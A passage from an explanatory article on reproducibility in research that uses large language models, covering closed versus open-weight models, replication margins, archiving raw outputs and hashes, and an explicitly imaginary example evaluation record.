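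Journals could make these items compulsory. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asks them to adopt an equivalent of CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials. The paper also advises caution about published studies that relied on a model's labels without checking how much those labels varied.

### Should researchers use closed models at all?

Critics object that outsiders cannot keep a copy of a closed model, so a published result depends on the company continuing to offer it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling that repeated the same labelling tasks over several months. Results from the language models varied more between rounds than those from crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay, except for an open-weight Llama model run on a local machine, which varied less. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling concluded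 that closed models fail both because nobody can regenerate their output exactly and because the results depend too much on one particular tool.

*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that psychologists prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. A journal could apply this by requiring authors to justify any use of a closed model.

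One reply is that research has long relied on measurements nobody can repeat exactly. Two trained people often label the same text differently, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that one person would probably label some texts differently a year later. They also call the 2024 comparison lopsided because it compared several models with a single pool of workers. A fairer test would have used several pools.

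Vilhuber's chapter *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares hosted models to the licensed software and external APIs that economists already use, but warns that AI systems make this familiar reproducibility problem considerably worse.

Another reply is that statistical replication is enough. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would count a replication as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean. The principle is sound, but a two-deviation margin is too strict when the original study made only a few runs. They report three runs of the open-weight model Gemma 4 on a political advertising task, with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so the margin would be 0.002 either way. Three runs give a poor estimate of both the mean and the spread. If scores follow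 a bell curve, a new run of the unchanged model would fall outside the margin about 23% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take a margin of about five standard deviations. With ten original runs, a new run would fall outside the two-deviation margin about 9% of the time.

A margin based only on noise also makes the noisiest studies easiest to replicate. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then make enough runs to detect it.

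The three standards of reproduction separate the points on which each side is right:

- **Identical text:** The critics are right that closed models fail this standard. However, human coders fail it too, and open-weight models meet it only if the hardware and software also stay the same.
- **Same score:** Statistical replication works on a closed model for as long as the provider serves it unchanged. Once the provider retires the model, the critics are right again.
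- **Same conclusion:** Retirement matters least here. If a finding about corporate filings disappears when a different competent model labels them, permanent access to the original model would not have made it more convincing.

The last defence of using closed models is that researchers must study the most capable systems through company APIs. This is decisive when the model is the subject of the research. Testing an open-weight model wouldn't show how often GPT-6 Astra refuses a request, and it would be strange to ask safety evaluators to justify testing the systems that people use.

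The defence is much weaker when researchers use the model as an instrument. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's experience, RoBERTa, a small open model that researchers train on their own labelled examples, still beats the best generative models on many labelling tasks. They build their method on open-weight models and treat a closed one as an optional final comparison.

Requiring researchers to justify using a closed model therefore seems reasonable for labelling and similar work, where the best justification is evidence that open models do the task worse. For research about a closed model itself, requiring a complete record is more useful. The two camps already overlap on reporting, since Barrie and Spirling both co-wrote *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* with Feuerriegel and many others.

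### What saved answers make possible

Saved answers let other researchers check a study after the model is no longer available. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared language models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. It used closed models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, as well as open-weight ones. When models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04.

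The paper's reproducibility statement treats the saved measurements as the reference for the reported numbers, and the protocol and code as the reference for tests of new models. Readers can use the measurements to recalculate the 0.04, or try another measure of agreement, without access to GPT-5.5. They can also rerun the protocol to test whether a newer model predicts itself better.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The study sent 320 requests to snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 at temperature 1, then ran the resulting programs and analysed the results. Rerunning the analysis gives the same numbers every time, partly because its statistical test goes through all 65,536 possible assignments instead of a random sample. Calling the models again gives what the paper calls "a new sample, not a replication", though under the three standards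 a new sample can still reproduce the score or the conclusion.

Complete responses are more useful than a list of marks because they allow regrading. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* corrected errors in its answer extraction by running a script on the stored responses. The originals were also deposited, so readers can check the correction. If only the extracted answers had been saved, correcting them would have meant querying the models again and mixing answers from two dates.

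Sometimes authors can't publish the text of requests and outputs, for example because a licence covers the source material. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* logs a hash of each one, along with token counts and lengths. A hash is a short code computed from a text that changes if even one character of the text changes. Someone who has the original text can use the hash to confirm that it matches, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. The release also contains the individual judgements, including failures and duplicates, so readers can redo the analysis, but they can't regrade the reports from these files.

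Even a log without text can expose a serious error. In a trial for the same study, an output limit of 32,000 tokens cut off 25% of the calls for one method of writing reports and 8% for another. A comparison at that limit would have penalised the first method for its longer outputs. Raising the limit to 48,000 tokens reduced the share of calls cut off to 1%.

Archived answers cover only the prompts that researchers sent to the model. In Żatuchin's experiment, Grok 4.5's most frequent set of six numbers made up 8% of its answers to one prompt. When the prompt mentioned the lottery, one set made up 72%. A researcher who had only the first set of answers could not have discovered this from them.

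An archive also cannot prove that the model would answer the same way again. Żatuchin made all 1,200 calls within about three minutes on one morning. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same six numbers in 101 of its 200 answers. The files don't show why, and Żatuchin could not rule out that a provider had returned stored answers to repeated prompts.

Readers also have to trust that the answers came from the named model. If researchers publish a hash of the whole archive on the day they finish collecting, they can later show that nobody has edited it since, but the hash would not reveal answers that were false from the start. To check for those, a second laboratory can rerun a sample of the questions while the model is still available.

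If researchers publish everything, a benchmark's questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models. A repository open only to approved researchers reduces this risk and still allows regrading.

### A completed record

Żatuchin's deployment record is a good example for a short study. Of the 1,200 calls, 12 failed because of rate limits, all on Mistral's model, and four answers from Claude Sonnet 5 did not contain six usable numbers. The remaining 1,184 answers went into the analysis, and the raw file includes the four unusable ones word for word. Claude was the only model with an explicit output limit, 128 tokens, so a column for stop reasons would help readers see whether the limit had cut off those four answers.

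The record below adds that column's information and the error bars. The evaluation and all its figures are imaginary.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Share of correct answers on the 200 questions of Benchmark X, version 1.0, at high effort |
| **Model ID requested** | `gpt-6-astra` |
| **Model ID returned** | `gpt-6-astra` in all 1,000 completed responses |
| **Dates** | One run each on 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 November 2026, at different hours; the archive gives the time of each call |
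| **Endpoint** | OpenAI's Responses API, called directly without a gateway |
| **Prompt** | One message per question, no solved examples, no tools; full text in the archive |
| **Settings sent** | High effort, limit of 32,000 output tokens, default service tier |
| **Settings not sent** | Temperature, top-p, seed |
| **Evidence that settings were accepted** | Every response listed the default tier. In test requests, temperature 0 returned an error and a 20-token limit stopped the answer at 20 tokens. On 20 questions, average reasoning rose from 2,100 tokens at low effort to 6,400 at high |
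| **Runs** | 5 runs of 200 questions |
| **Failures and retries** | 1,019 requests sent; 16 rate-limit errors and 3 timeouts, all successful on the first retry |
| **Refusals** | 7 responses, on 3 questions; marked wrong |
| **Cut-off answers** | 4 responses; marked wrong |
| **Grader** | Answer-matching script, version 1.2. Version 1.1 missed answers such as "B is correct". Regrading the saved responses changed 6 results and raised the score from 70.4% to 71.0% |
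| **Score** | 71.0% (710 of 1,000). Single runs: 70.5%, 73.0%, 69.0%, 71.5%, 71.0%. Without refusals: 71.5% (710 of 993) |
| **Standard error, same questions** | 0.8 points |
| **Standard error, new questions** | 2.8 points; 95% interval from 65.5% to 76.5% |
| **Margin for a repeat** | Another five-run average on the same questions should fall within 2.1 points |
| **Raw outputs** | All 1,019 request records, with response text, stop reasons and token counts, in a public repository with a published hash. The API does not return the hidden reasoning |

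Suppose a second laboratory repeats this evaluation in January and averages 68.0%. The 3-point gap is outside the margin, so the laboratory compares its responses with the archived ones. If 34 of its answers were cut off, compared with 4 in November, the extra 30 could account for the whole drop. The laboratory could then rerun those questions with a higher limit before concluding that the model had become less accurate.
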